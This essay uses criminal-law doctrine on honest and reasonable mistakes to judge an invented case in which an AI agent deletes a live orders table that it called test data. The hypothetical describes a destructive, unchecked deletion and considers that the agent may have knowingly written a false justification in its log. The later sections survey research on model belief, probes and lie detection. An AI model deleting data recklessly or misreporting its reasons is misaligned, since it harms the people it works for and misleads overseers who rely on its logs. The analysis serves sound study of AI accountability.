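# When an AI system's wrong action should count as an honest mistake

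## What criminal law asks about a mistaken belief

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the circumstances of an act, such as the belief that a gun is empty or that a driver has a licence. Criminal courts have been deciding for well over a century when such a belief excuses the person who acted on it. They mostly ask whether the belief was honest, meaning that the person really held it at the time, and whether it was reasonable, meaning that the available evidence and the checks made were good enough to support it, given what was at stake. Anyone judging a harmful action by an AI system faces a similar problem. The legal tests are a useful place to start because judges developed them in cases where defendants had a strong incentive to claim mistakes they had not made.

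Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear old test data out of its order system. The agent finds a table called "orders_staging", reads the first few rows, and sees a customer named Test User. It writes in its reasoning that the table holds test data and is safe to remove, then deletes it. The table held live orders. Engineers had switched the business over to it a month earlier without renaming it, and a query for the newest entry would have returned an order from that morning.

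An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by using tools. It runs a command or queries a database, reads the result and chooses the next step, often continuing for a long time without anyone approving each step. Its chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts. The sentence about test data in the example appears in this text. Investigators naturally turn to the chain of thought first. It is evidence of what the agent took to be true, though a model can write reasoning that does not match what drove its choice.

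So the log fits several accounts. The agent may have believed what it wrote, whether or not it had examined the evidence properly. It may have had doubts and settled on the reading that let it finish the job. Or it may have known the orders were live and written the sentence for whoever would read the log. The orders are gone in every case, but the remedy depends on which account is true, because a better table name might prevent an innocent mistake but would do nothing about dishonesty.

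Courts sort human defendants into roughly these groups. They first look at what the offence requires, because a mistake can help a defendant in two different ways.

### When an honest belief is enough

For most serious offences, the prosecution must prove a fault element, or *mens rea*, along with the act. This is a state of mind such as intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Theft requires dishonesty, so a woman who takes someone else's coat thinking it is hers has not committed theft. Her mistake means that an element of the crime is missing, so strictly speaking there is no completed crime to excuse.

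If the mistake works that way, the quality of her reasons should not matter. English judges took a long time to accept this. In *R v Tolson* (1889), a woman was charged with bigamy after remarrying in the reasonable belief that her husband was dead. Cave J spoke of a belief that was honest *and* reasonable, and other judges repeated both adjectives for most of the following century. Lord Nicholls described how they came to drop "reasonable" in his House of Lords speech in *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000).

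The most notorious step came in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Morgan* (1975), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Morgan told three fellow servicemen to have sex with his wife and said that she would only pretend to refuse. She screamed and struggled while they held her down. At trial the men said that they had believed she was consenting, and the judge told the jury that such a belief could help them only if they had reasonable grounds for it. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the judge was wrong, because a man who really believed that the woman consented did not have the guilty mind that rape then required, however bad his reasons. It still upheld the convictions, because it did not think that a properly instructed jury would have believed the men.

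The defendant in the next case, *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), was more sympathetic. Gladstone Williams was on a bus home from work when he saw a man named Mason dragging a youth along the street and, by Williams's account, hitting him repeatedly. Williams got off and asked Mason what he was doing. Mason had seen the youth seize a woman's handbag. By his own account, Mason explained this to Williams and falsely added that he was a police officer, but he had no warrant card to show. Williams punched him. The trial judge told the jury that a belief that Mason was acting unlawfully could excuse Williams only if it rested on reasonable grounds, and the jury convicted. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because Williams was entitled to be judged on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, whether or not that belief was reasonable.

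*Beckford v The Queen* (1987) extended the rule to killing. Beckford, an armed police officer in Jamaica, went with colleagues to a house where, he said, a man was reported to be terrorising his own mother with a gun. Beckford shot and killed the man, who he said had run out of the back door with what looked like a firearm and shot at the police. Nobody found a gun. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Jamaica, held that the jury should have considered whether Beckford honestly believed he was under attack, and that the belief did not have to be reasonable. If he did believe it, he did not intend to use unlawful force.

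A court judges the defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, but his belief does not determine what he could lawfully do in response. Under *Beckford v The Queen*, the force must still be reasonable in the circumstances as he took them to be, so a man who honestly expects a shove may not defend himself with a shotgun.

Lord Nicholls gave the argument of principle for this in *B. (A Minor) v DPP*. The defendant was charged with inciting a child under fourteen to an act of gross indecency, and the issue was how to treat a defendant who thought the child was older. He argued that if an offence requires a certain state of mind, a court that convicts someone who lacked it, on the ground that a reasonable person would have known better, is punishing negligence, whatever the offence is called. He accepted that Parliament may make negligence a crime, but said that courts should not do so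 on its behalf.

A jury can treat the unreasonableness of a belief as evidence that the defendant did not hold it. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, explained in *Williams* that unreasonableness is relevant only to that question, and no longer matters once the jury accepts that the defendant held the belief. Lord Griffiths, who gave the judgment in *Beckford*, thought juries would only exceptionally accept a belief without reasonable grounds. He answered fears of a flood of invented self-defence claims by saying that England had not experienced one.

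That reassurance applies less well to AI systems. Jurors know roughly what a person could believe because they are people themselves. Language models make errors that no competent person would make, even though they also do work that few people could do. The fact that no person could have believed something is therefore weaker evidence that a model did not believe it.

### When the belief must also be reasonable

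For some offences, the prosecution need not prove any state of mind about a key fact. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it is common in road traffic, food safety and pollution law. Because no state of mind about that fact is required, a mistake about it cannot show that one was missing. The mistake instead works as a true excuse, and courts attach a condition to it.

The leading Australian case is *Proudman v Dayman* (1941). Annie Proudman let a man named Hawke drive her car on a South Australian road when he had no current licence, and a magistrate's court convicted her of permitting an unlicensed person to drive. She said she had believed he was licensed. One judge accepted this and set the conviction aside, three others restored it, and the High Court of Australia refused her leave to appeal.

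Dixon J agreed that the prosecution did not have to prove that the defendant knew Hawke was unlicensed, but he did not think this made her belief irrelevant. As a general rule, he wrote, a person has an excuse if she honestly and reasonably believed in facts that would have made her act innocent. He thought the presumption in favour of this excuse still applied, though more weakly, to laws on health, safety and the like, where a legislature deliberately makes individuals responsible for running their affairs without harm to the public. He saw no sufficient reason to exclude the excuse from the licensing law. McTiernan J would have excluded it because, in his view, she had let Hawke drive without a licence and nothing she believed could make a difference. A rule under which even a reasonable mistake is no excuse is called absolute liability.

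This excuse requires the mistake to be reasonable, although English judges later abandoned that requirement for offences with a fault element, because its justification is moral. In *Tolson*, Cave J said that punishing someone for an act she honestly and reasonably believed to be lawful was "revolting to the moral sense". Four judges of the High Court of Australia quoted him in *CTM v The Queen* (2008) and added that this moral sense, at least in Australian law, does not extend to unreasonable mistakes. The excuse exists to protect blameless people, and someone who could easily have found out the truth is not blameless.

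The outcome of a case can depend on which of the two rules applies, as it did in *He Kaw Teh v The Queen* (1985). Customs officers in Melbourne found 2.788 kilograms of heroin under a false bottom in He Kaw Teh's bag, and the trial judge told the jury that the prosecution did not need to prove any state of mind. A majority of the High Court disagreed. As the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) recounts in *Protections from statutory encroachments*, the majority read the importing offence as requiring intention, because courts presume that Parliament does not mean to create strict liability unless it has made that unmistakably clear. The possible penalty of life imprisonment also supported that reading. So a traveller who honestly did not know what was in the bag did not have to show that his ignorance was reasonable.

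The same sorting helps with the deleted orders. If somebody accuses the agent of sabotage, or of lying in its log, an honest belief that the table held test data rebuts the accusation, even if the belief was foolish. If the complaint is that the agent deleted live orders, an honest belief is not enough to excuse it, and the agent's owner will want to know why it did not check the newest row. People who disagree about whether an AI system "made an honest mistake" are often responding to different complaints.

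Section 9.2 of Australia's federal Criminal Code makes the second kind of excuse a statutory defence. It protects a person who considered whether certain facts existed, formed a mistaken but reasonable belief about them, and would have committed no offence had the belief been true. The standard is stricter than it sounds, as an example in the Attorney-General's Department's commentary for practitioners, *9.2 Mistake of fact (strict liability)*, shows. A fisherman was convicted of possessing underweight crayfish tails even though he had taken precautions. He conceded that it would be "utterly unreasonable" to believe that his checks caught every undersized fish, so he could not claim a reasonable belief that there were none in the catch. Because the defence covers reasonable mistakes rather than reasonable behaviour, it did not matter whether the risk was worth taking.

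This rule would be severe for an agent. Suppose an agent knows that its filter for spotting live records works 99 times in 100. Even if the agent takes every reasonable care, it can never justifiably believe that every record it deletes is test data. A standard for systems that act on probabilities has to allow risks worth taking, and the scale of fault in American law does.

### Four levels of fault

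The *Model Penal Code* is a model statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics, published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy or adapt. Its provisions on fault have been its greatest influence on American criminal law, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). Before it, American statutes used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* notes, had no fixed meaning. The drafters wanted legislatures to use four terms and nothing else. In section 2.02 the definitions of purpose and knowledge vary with whether the point at issue is the person's conduct, its result or the surrounding circumstances, while recklessness and negligence have a single definition each. Mistakes of fact mostly concern the circumstances, and there the definitions come to this:

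| Level of fault | State of mind about the circumstance | The deleted orders |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Is aware that it exists, or believes or hopes that it does | The agent wants to destroy live orders and believes or hopes that these are live |
| Knowledge | Is aware that it exists | The agent knows that the orders are live and deletes them to complete the task |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it exists | The agent notes that the orders may be live and deletes them anyway |
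| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk and is not | The agent never notices signs that plainly called for a check |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person, considering the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew, so a small lapse of attention is not even negligence. The risk must also be unjustifiable, a condition the fisherman's rule lacks. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a record may well be justifiable if a backup can restore it in a minute, but probably not if the record is the only copy of a patient's file.

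Under section 2.04 of the Code, ignorance or mistake is a defence if it negates the state of mind that the offence requires. For offences with a fault element, this rule determines whether an honest belief is enough or the belief must also be reasonable. An honest belief that the orders were test data defeats a charge that requires knowledge, even if the grounds for the belief are weak. Only a belief held without negligence defeats a charge of negligence, and the Code defines a "reasonable belief" as one that the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding.

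Recklessness is the difficult level of fault, because belief comes in degrees. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the table holds test data. In ordinary speech, it believes the data are test data. But it is also aware of a 10% chance of wiping out live orders, and if it goes ahead without running the query that would settle the question, its belief does not clear it of recklessness. This matters more because recklessness is the Code's default. If a statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The words "probably test data" in a chain of thought are therefore some evidence of honesty and also some evidence that the agent noticed a risk and ignored it.

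### The steps a person took

English law eventually abandoned the *Morgan* rule for rape, the offence at issue in that case. Under section 1 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which came into force in May 2004, a man commits rape if he intentionally penetrates another person who does not consent and he "does not reasonably believe" that the person consents. In deciding whether a belief was reasonable, the court looks at all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out whether the person consented. *Proving Consent in Sexual Cases*, a journal article on the reform, describes it as rewriting the fault element and abolishing the *Morgan* defence.

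Lord Nicholls had said that only Parliament should make this change, and there is a good argument for making it in rape cases. The other person is present and can easily be asked, and a wrong guess does terrible harm to someone who had no part in making it. When checking is that easy and a mistake that harmful, a man who doesn't bother to check has done something wrong even if his belief is honest, and a test of honesty alone ignores that wrong. The argument weakens as checking gets harder. Williams had seconds to decide whether a boy was being beaten, and Beckford, on his own account, was under fire. English law still uses both tests, honest belief in self-defence and reasonable belief in rape.

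An agent deleting a database is in a position much closer to the first than to Beckford's, because the query takes a moment and the orders will still be there afterwards. Looking at the steps an agent took is also practical, since they usually leave a direct trace and a belief does not. The log shows, in order and with times, which queries the agent ran, which files it opened and whether it messaged a human. An investigator can establish those facts before forming any view about what the model believed. Under the statute's wording, the steps are one circumstance among others and should not be assessed too mechanically, so an agent that ran six checks, all on the wrong table, would still have a poor case.

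### Never having thought about it

Mrs Proudman lost because the courts did not accept her account. Dixon J went further and doubted whether she had "thought at all" about Hawke's licence. Rich A.C.J. wrote that "she did not inquire, and a fair inference is that she did not care." A person who has not considered a matter has no belief about it, and so cannot have a mistaken one.

People say "I thought he had a licence" when they mean only that they were surprised to learn he had none. In a 1992 judgment quoted by the Attorney-General's Department, Gleeson CJ distinguished three states of mind in a car owner who lets an unlicensed person drive. She makes a mistake of fact if she positively believes that the driver has a licence, but not if she never thought about it. In the third case, she has considered the matter in a general way and knows of no particular reason to stop him. Gleeson CJ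 said that whether this vague assumption counts as a mistake of fact might depend on the particular case and on the purpose of the law she broke.

Section 9.2 requires that the person "considered whether or not facts existed". The committee behind the rule feared that excusing ignorance would reduce strict liability to something like negligence. According to the commentary, the rule in effect creates a duty to inquire. The one exception is that someone who has checked before, and honestly and reasonably believes that nothing has changed, need not check again. For example, a woman who checks a friend's licence before lending him her car still has a defence if she lends it to him again a fortnight later, unaware that the licence has lapsed.

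The difference between ignorance and mistake matters only when someone is accused of carelessness. It does not matter for offences that require knowledge, because someone who never thought about a fact did not know it, and neither did someone who got it wrong. The *Model Penal Code* therefore treats "ignorance or mistake" together.

Agents produce all of Gleeson CJ's variants, and these can look alike in a log. In the invented case, the agent wrote that the table held test data, which at least has the form of a positive belief. If the agent had instead run the deletion as the fourth of nine clean-up commands, without mentioning what the table contained, nothing in the log would support the natural report that it "mistakenly believed" the orders were test data. The repair may also differ, since better evidence does not help a system that never considered what the table contained. The rule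 about earlier checks has a counterpart for agents. An agent that confirmed on Monday that the table was a test table, and relied on this on Thursday, made a mistake, but whether the mistake was reasonable depends on how often such tables change.

The people who deployed the agent may be at fault even if the agent is not. *12.5 Mistake of fact (strict liability)*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, sets out a similar rule for human employees. A company may rely on an employee's reasonable mistake only if it proves that it took proper care itself, and poor supervision or a failure to pass on information can show that it did not. In the invented case, the company could be at fault for the agent's reasonable mistake because nobody told the agent that the business now ran on a table with "staging" in its name. The commentary adds that a company has no defence of mistake where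 one worker was reasonably mistaken but others whose conduct made up the offence were merely ignorant, which matters for anyone running several agents at once.

### The questions in order

We can use all of these distinctions without supposing that an AI system can be guilty of a crime. They separate causes of a bad action that look the same from outside. The following questions apply them to the agent and the deleted orders.

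1. *What did the system believe?* If it never considered whether the orders were live, this is a case of ignorance, and talk of a mistaken belief is out of place.
2. *Was the belief sincere?* The sentence in the log may report what the agent took to be true, or it may have been written for the reader's benefit. Honesty has to come before reasonableness, because a good liar picks a belief that would have been reasonable.
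3. *Was it kept alive by avoiding evidence?* An agent that suspects the orders are live and steers away from the query that would confirm it is close to what lawyers call wilful blindness, which many courts treat as knowledge.
4. *Was it reasonable?* This depends on the evidence within reach, the checks the agent made, and what an error would cost.
5. *Would the act have been right had it been true?* A false belief about what the rules allow generally does not excuse, and nor, as the judges held in the High Court of Australia's *Bell v Tasmania* (2021), does a mistake of fact that would still have left the act an offence.

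The last of these questions sometimes makes the others unnecessary. If the company had told the agent to delete nothing without a human's approval, the deletion would have been wrong even if every row in the table had been test data. Every question also raises the issue of how sure an investigator must be and who has to prove what.

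## Whether a model can be said to believe anything

All five questions assume that the agent believed something about the orders, or could have. Many people deny this. They hold that a language model produces likely text, including the agent's sentence about test data, so asking whether the agent meant that sentence makes no more sense than asking whether a calculator means its answers. If they are right, there is no difference between an honest mistake and a lie in a machine, and we can judge only the deletion.

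The courts never had to decide whether Gladstone Williams or Mrs Proudman could hold beliefs, because nobody doubts that people can. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and so about whether a model can have one and how to find out.

### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has particular beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it has those beliefs, along with goals, and acts sensibly on them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. On his view, a thing can have a belief without containing anything that looks like that belief written down. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies this view to language models, so that a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief.

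If the agent believed that the orders were test data, we would expect it to delete them without a backup, report the job as routine, and stop if it came across an order from that morning. If it knew they were live, we would not expect it to stop, because the new order would give it no new information. The two attributions therefore lead to different predictions, which is all this view requires. The best argument for the view is that we also attribute beliefs to each other without looking inside anyone's head, as the jury in *Morgan* had to.

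The usual objection is that the view attributes beliefs to too many things. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. Philosophers who want to avoid this add background conditions that a system must meet before good predictions count toward its having them.

How good the predictions are is something researchers can measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game of that name, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to guess. They made sixteen separate requests about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between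 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief about the case, and that it governed each decision *j* like this:

log-odds(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds(*z*), with β*ⱼ* greater than 0

Here α and β are constants for each kind of decision, so a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, the exercise would prove little, because a flexible enough formula can represent any behaviour with a single number.

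In the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well. It ordered cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weak models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what strong models do, though the experiment used single questions with a yes-or-no fact behind them, which are very different from the long series of commands an agent may run. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

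### Belief as something the model uses

Other philosophers think that good predictions aren't enough, and that a believer must also contain a representation of the fact and use it. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and the model leaves nuts out of a recipe twenty messages later. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use a similar case in *Where is the Mind?* to show the difference. A follower of Dennett might already say the model believes the user is allergic to nuts, while a representationalist would also look for something inside the model that carries this information and helps produce the recipe.

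Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for looking for beliefs inside a model. An economist can find out what people think is likely by letting them bet money on it, but a model cannot collect winnings and may not want them. Researchers with access to a network can, however, read and alter every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain. Part of this argument is out of date. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could say that models did little except output text and made no long-term plans, but an agent that runs commands for hours gives investigators far more behaviour to study.

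Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the objection that a model only predicts the next word. Training rewarded the model for predicting the next word, but that leaves open how the model does it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth, at least some of the time, as a way of doing so. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

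Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each more or less well. To test whether a representation meets them, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that takes the numbers inside the network while the network processes a sentence and works out whether it marks the sentence as true.

| Condition | What it requires | A pass | A failure |
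|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on settled matters that the model ought to know | "Paris is the capital of France" reads as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | True and false sentences give the same spread of readings |
| Coherence | The readings follow the meaning through rewording, negation and combination | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading | "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" both read as true |
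| Uniformity | One way of reading works across subjects | A probe trained on sentences about cities also sorts sentences about plants | The same probe can only guess about plants |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in choosing its output | Researchers push "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model now recommends a newspaper for the rain | They push it just as far, and the model still recommends the umbrella |

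Herrmann and Levinstein treat the demand for accuracy as a starting point for studying mistakes. A traveller learning an unknown language has to assume that the speakers are right about whether it is raining before working out what they are wrong about. Similarly, a researcher has to find the model's representation of truth on easy facts before using it to detect a false belief. But on easy facts the truth coincides with other things, such as what most Westerners believe or what anyone can look up online, and a probe may have found one of those instead.

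Something similar happened with early probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a well-known probing method on LLaMA 30b. Their probes sorted true scientific statements from false ones with 81% to 83% accuracy. When the statements were negated with the word "not", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. New probes trained on the original statements and several hundred negated sentences on another subject still reached only 53% to 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but stopped doing so after a small change in the sentences.

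Later probes are better. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), they carry over well between five basic types of truth and to most tests of honesty, but do little better than guessing on lies that models tell to please a user. A single probe trained on all the types together performs well, which suggests that a general representation exists and that narrow training recovers only part of it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes carry over much less well when a task takes a few more steps of reasoning. Uniformity therefore holds only partly, and more for simple facts than for conclusions an agent has to work out. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

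Without examining a model's internals, researchers can also test whether its stated beliefs guide its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patients' details, asked in one conversation how likely a disease was, and asked in another for a diagnosis. If the stated probability is the belief that guides the diagnosis, anyone who knows the probability should learn nothing more about the patient's health from the diagnosis. In all sixteen pairings of model and medical task, the diagnosis did add information, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out. The gap was small for the strongest models. Adding the diagnosis reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing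 the test would not have proved belief either, because a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass.

### Belief as part of a role

Murray Shanahan has the best-known account on which models only appear to believe things. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) separates the simulator, roughly the network and the process that draws words from it, from the characters it produces. A character can seem to have beliefs and goals if the simulator plays it convincingly. The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no one behind the character with views of their own.

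This account explains why a model will tell one user that the earth goes round the sun and deny it to another who has asked it to play Aristotle. Rival accounts make this harder to explain, because anyone who attributes a belief about astronomy to the model must say which answer expresses it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play fifteen historical characters and used probes to measure how the network represented false statements that each character would have accepted. For Darwin, one such statement was that light travels through an invisible aether. They scored the statements on a scale from 0 for a typical falsehood to 1 for a typical truth. Llama 3.3 70B, lightly trained to speak as a character, did so almost perfectly, but the scores of these false statements rose by only 0.05. When the researchers asked whether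 it was sure and said that many experts disagreed, it stood by the statements 14% of the time.

Other kinds of training had larger effects. A method designed to instil a whole character raised the score by about 0.12, and the model then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in general. The score for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model used its false claims in later reasoning 82% of the time.

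These results suggest that an investigator can test whether a model is playing a role or holds a belief, though some cases fall in between. They support Shanahan about Aristotle and Darwin, but they also show that some states are more than role-play. Shanahan and colleagues allow that once a model can affect the world, through email for instance, the line between playing an agent and being one begins to look "a little moot". The company that lost its orders would probably agree, but it would still want to know whether the character that deleted them would have stopped on seeing that morning's order.

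### Doubts about confidence

Whether the agent was reckless depends partly on how confident it was that the table held test data. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and question the methods for measuring these credences.

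The simplest method is to ask. But a model draws its words at random from a range of likely ones, so a reply of "90%" is one of several it might have given. Researchers can ask a hundred times instead and count the answers. The count then depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model's opinion. One of them, the temperature *T*, enters the formula that turns the network's raw score *x* for each possible word *k* into a probability:

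*pₖ* = exp(*xₖ*/*T*) / Σ*ᵢ* exp(*xᵢ*/*T*)

Suppose the agent can answer only "test" or "live", and at a temperature of 1 it outputs "test" 88 times in 100. The same network would output "test" 98 times in 100 at half that temperature and 73 times at double. Keeling and Street suggest that 1, the usual value in training, may be a defensible choice, but they see no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match a credence.

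A third method uses the probability of the word "Yes" to measure a model's credence in a claim. But the probability of a word is not the same as credence in a claim. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, nobody knows how to account for a 12% chance of the word "probably", and rephrasing "Are the orders live?" as "Is it true that the orders are live?" can change all the figures.

Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer this. In the best models, the probability given in reply to one plain request had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. A strong model's stated probability is therefore a decent guide to its choices, even though no one has supplied the mechanism that Keeling and Street asked for. It is a much poorer guide in weak models, and relying on it assumes that the model has no reason to distort its answer.

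### Wording, copies and long sessions

People also answer the same question differently when it is worded differently, so some inconsistency is compatible with belief. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in models by posing the same choice in three ways. They told the model to act if the chance of an event was above one in three, or said that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. All three call for the same decision. Weaker models often required a higher chance before taking the bet, but such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined this way. An investigator should still put a question in more than one form, especially to a small model.

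Models, unlike people, have copies, which makes it harder to say what a model believes. A company can run the same network in thousands of conversations at once, and each copy may reason its way to a different view. Smolin and Wilder had two models think about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of thinking. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the stretches of thinking. If the company asks a fresh copy on Friday whether "orders_staging" holds test data, the answer is only partial evidence of what the copy that deleted the orders believed.

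A model's views can also shift within one session. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and that Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the other side. The models' choices of tools moved in the same direction, so the change affected what they did as well as what they said.

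The change extends to the network's internal marking of truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation to Gemma 3 27B in which a model promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, the network marked false answers about chakras as factual and true ones as not factual, while its marking of basic science stayed roughly the same. When the script was an argument between two copies about whether they are conscious, the marking shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had little effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, since the marking flipped even when another model had written the conversation.

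An agent that reads a new row and revises its view of the table is doing what a believer should. A view that changes without evidence, because of who the model has been talking to, counts against belief. Views that a model has only from its prompt may be more fragile. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models gave up false facts supplied in the prompt more easily under push-back than facts instilled by training on thousands of documents. Nearly everything an agent thinks about a particular database comes from its prompt and the results of its commands.

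### Which thing is the believer

If the log contains a belief, something must hold it, and there are several candidates. The network is an awkward one, because it is a set of numbers that stays fixed during a conversation and was not trained on this company's table. The hardware is a worse candidate, because one machine may serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas.

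Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest established candidate is the instance, meaning the network as it runs through one conversation, wherever the computing happens. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the thread, which also survives a switch from one network to another mid-conversation. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all of these candidates, arguing that little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network carries forward much of its earlier processing as well as the words.

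They add the character to the list. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had come to speak as a conscious being and altered the stored traces of its earlier replies without changing the words. Before the change, the model answered "who are you?" as a ghost in the machine in all ten trials. Afterwards, it answered as a language model in all ten. So a character can have a real basis inside the network, and one conversation may contain more than one character.

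The instance is the most useful choice for judging an action, because it read the first few rows, could have queried the newest one, and deleted the table. The case is harder when the network marks the orders as live while the character writes that they are test data, much as the network behind the Darwin character marked the aether as false. It would be a mistake to settle that case by definition in favour of whichever one wrote the log, because the investigator needs to know which state led to the deletion.

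### A working sense of belief

A modest notion of belief is enough for the legal questions. On this notion, an agent believed something if, during the session, it was in a state that responded to evidence on the matter and guided its actions across varied situations.

In the case of the deleted orders, whether the agent believed that the table held test data depends on what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. It believed this if it would have held off on deleting the table had the first rows included that morning's order, left the table out if asked to add up the month's sales, and warned that the addresses were fake if asked to email every customer. If the agent only stated the view in one sentence before the deletion, and nothing else it did or would have done depended on it, the sentence does not show a belief.

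A thermometer fails this test because it responds to warmth but guides no varied actions of its own. The lightly trained Darwin also fails, because it usually drops the claim about the aether when challenged and seldom reasons from it. It is enough that some evidence would have changed the agent's course, even if the agent responds to evidence badly. People hold on to convenient beliefs despite strong evidence, and if a definition excluded such beliefs, unreasonable mistakes would not count as mistakes.

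Dennett's followers can accept this as it stands. Herrmann and Levinstein would want to find the state inside the network, and probes, where they work, help show that it is there. Someone who shares Shanahan's view can take "the agent believed" as shorthand for a fact about the character without changing the tests. Keeling and Street's doubts mostly concern exact figures, so it is safer to say that the agent was fairly sure than that it was 90% sure.

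The working sense of belief does not decide whether the agent is conscious. Keeling and Street observe that someone can accept that a model has credences and deny that it has any experiences, because a state can function as a belief without feeling like anything. Whether blame or punishment requires more is a separate question. Courts have not needed to settle questions about experience to find out what someone believed. Dixon J wanted to know whether Mrs Proudman had thought about Hawke's licence, and did not ask what thinking about it was like.

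## Testing whether a stated belief was sincere

An agent that can hold beliefs can also write things it does not believe. The log entry about test data was false, and the engineers need to know whether the agent believed it when it wrote it. English judges distinguished false statements from dishonest ones in a dispute about trams.

### Error and fraud

An Act of 1882 let a company in Plymouth run trams by horse, or by steam if the Board of Trade consented. In a prospectus issued the following February, the directors left out the condition and told investors that the company had the right to use steam. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent except on certain stretches of the line, the company went into liquidation, and Peek sued the directors for deceit. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for what they said. In *Derry v Peek*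 (1889), the House of Lords reversed that decision because the directors had honestly believed the statement.

Lord Herschell defined fraud as making a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, meaning without caring whether it is true. He thought recklessness was a kind of disbelief, since someone who does not care whether a statement is true cannot really believe it. An honest belief therefore rules out fraud, however careless the person was in forming it. "Recklessly" has a narrower meaning here than in the *Model Penal Code*. An agent that goes ahead while only 90% sure may be reckless about the orders in the Code's sense, but its statement about test data is not a lie, even though it overstates how sure the agent is.

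The judges still had to decide what the five directors had believed. Lord Herschell, like Lord Lane in *Williams*, treated weak grounds for a belief as evidence against its sincerity. He also compared the directors with people who lacked their motives. Four of them had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, which gave them a reason to publish whatever the promoters wanted. The fifth, a barrister named Wilde, had not, but he agreed to the same wording. General Hutchinson, who knew what the Act required, had made the same mistake in a report to the Board of Trade. An error is more likely to be sincere if people with nothing to gain from it also make it.

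An investigator can set up this comparison with a model by removing the incentive and asking again. But William Derry's evidence shows a weakness in the method. He knew that the company needed consent, but said this never crossed his mind when the prospectus came out because he took it for granted that consent would be given. If somebody had asked him that day whether the company needed consent, he would presumably have said yes, contradicting the prospectus. The House of Lords still found that he believed what the prospectus said. Like a person, a model can know something and fail to connect it with what it is writing.

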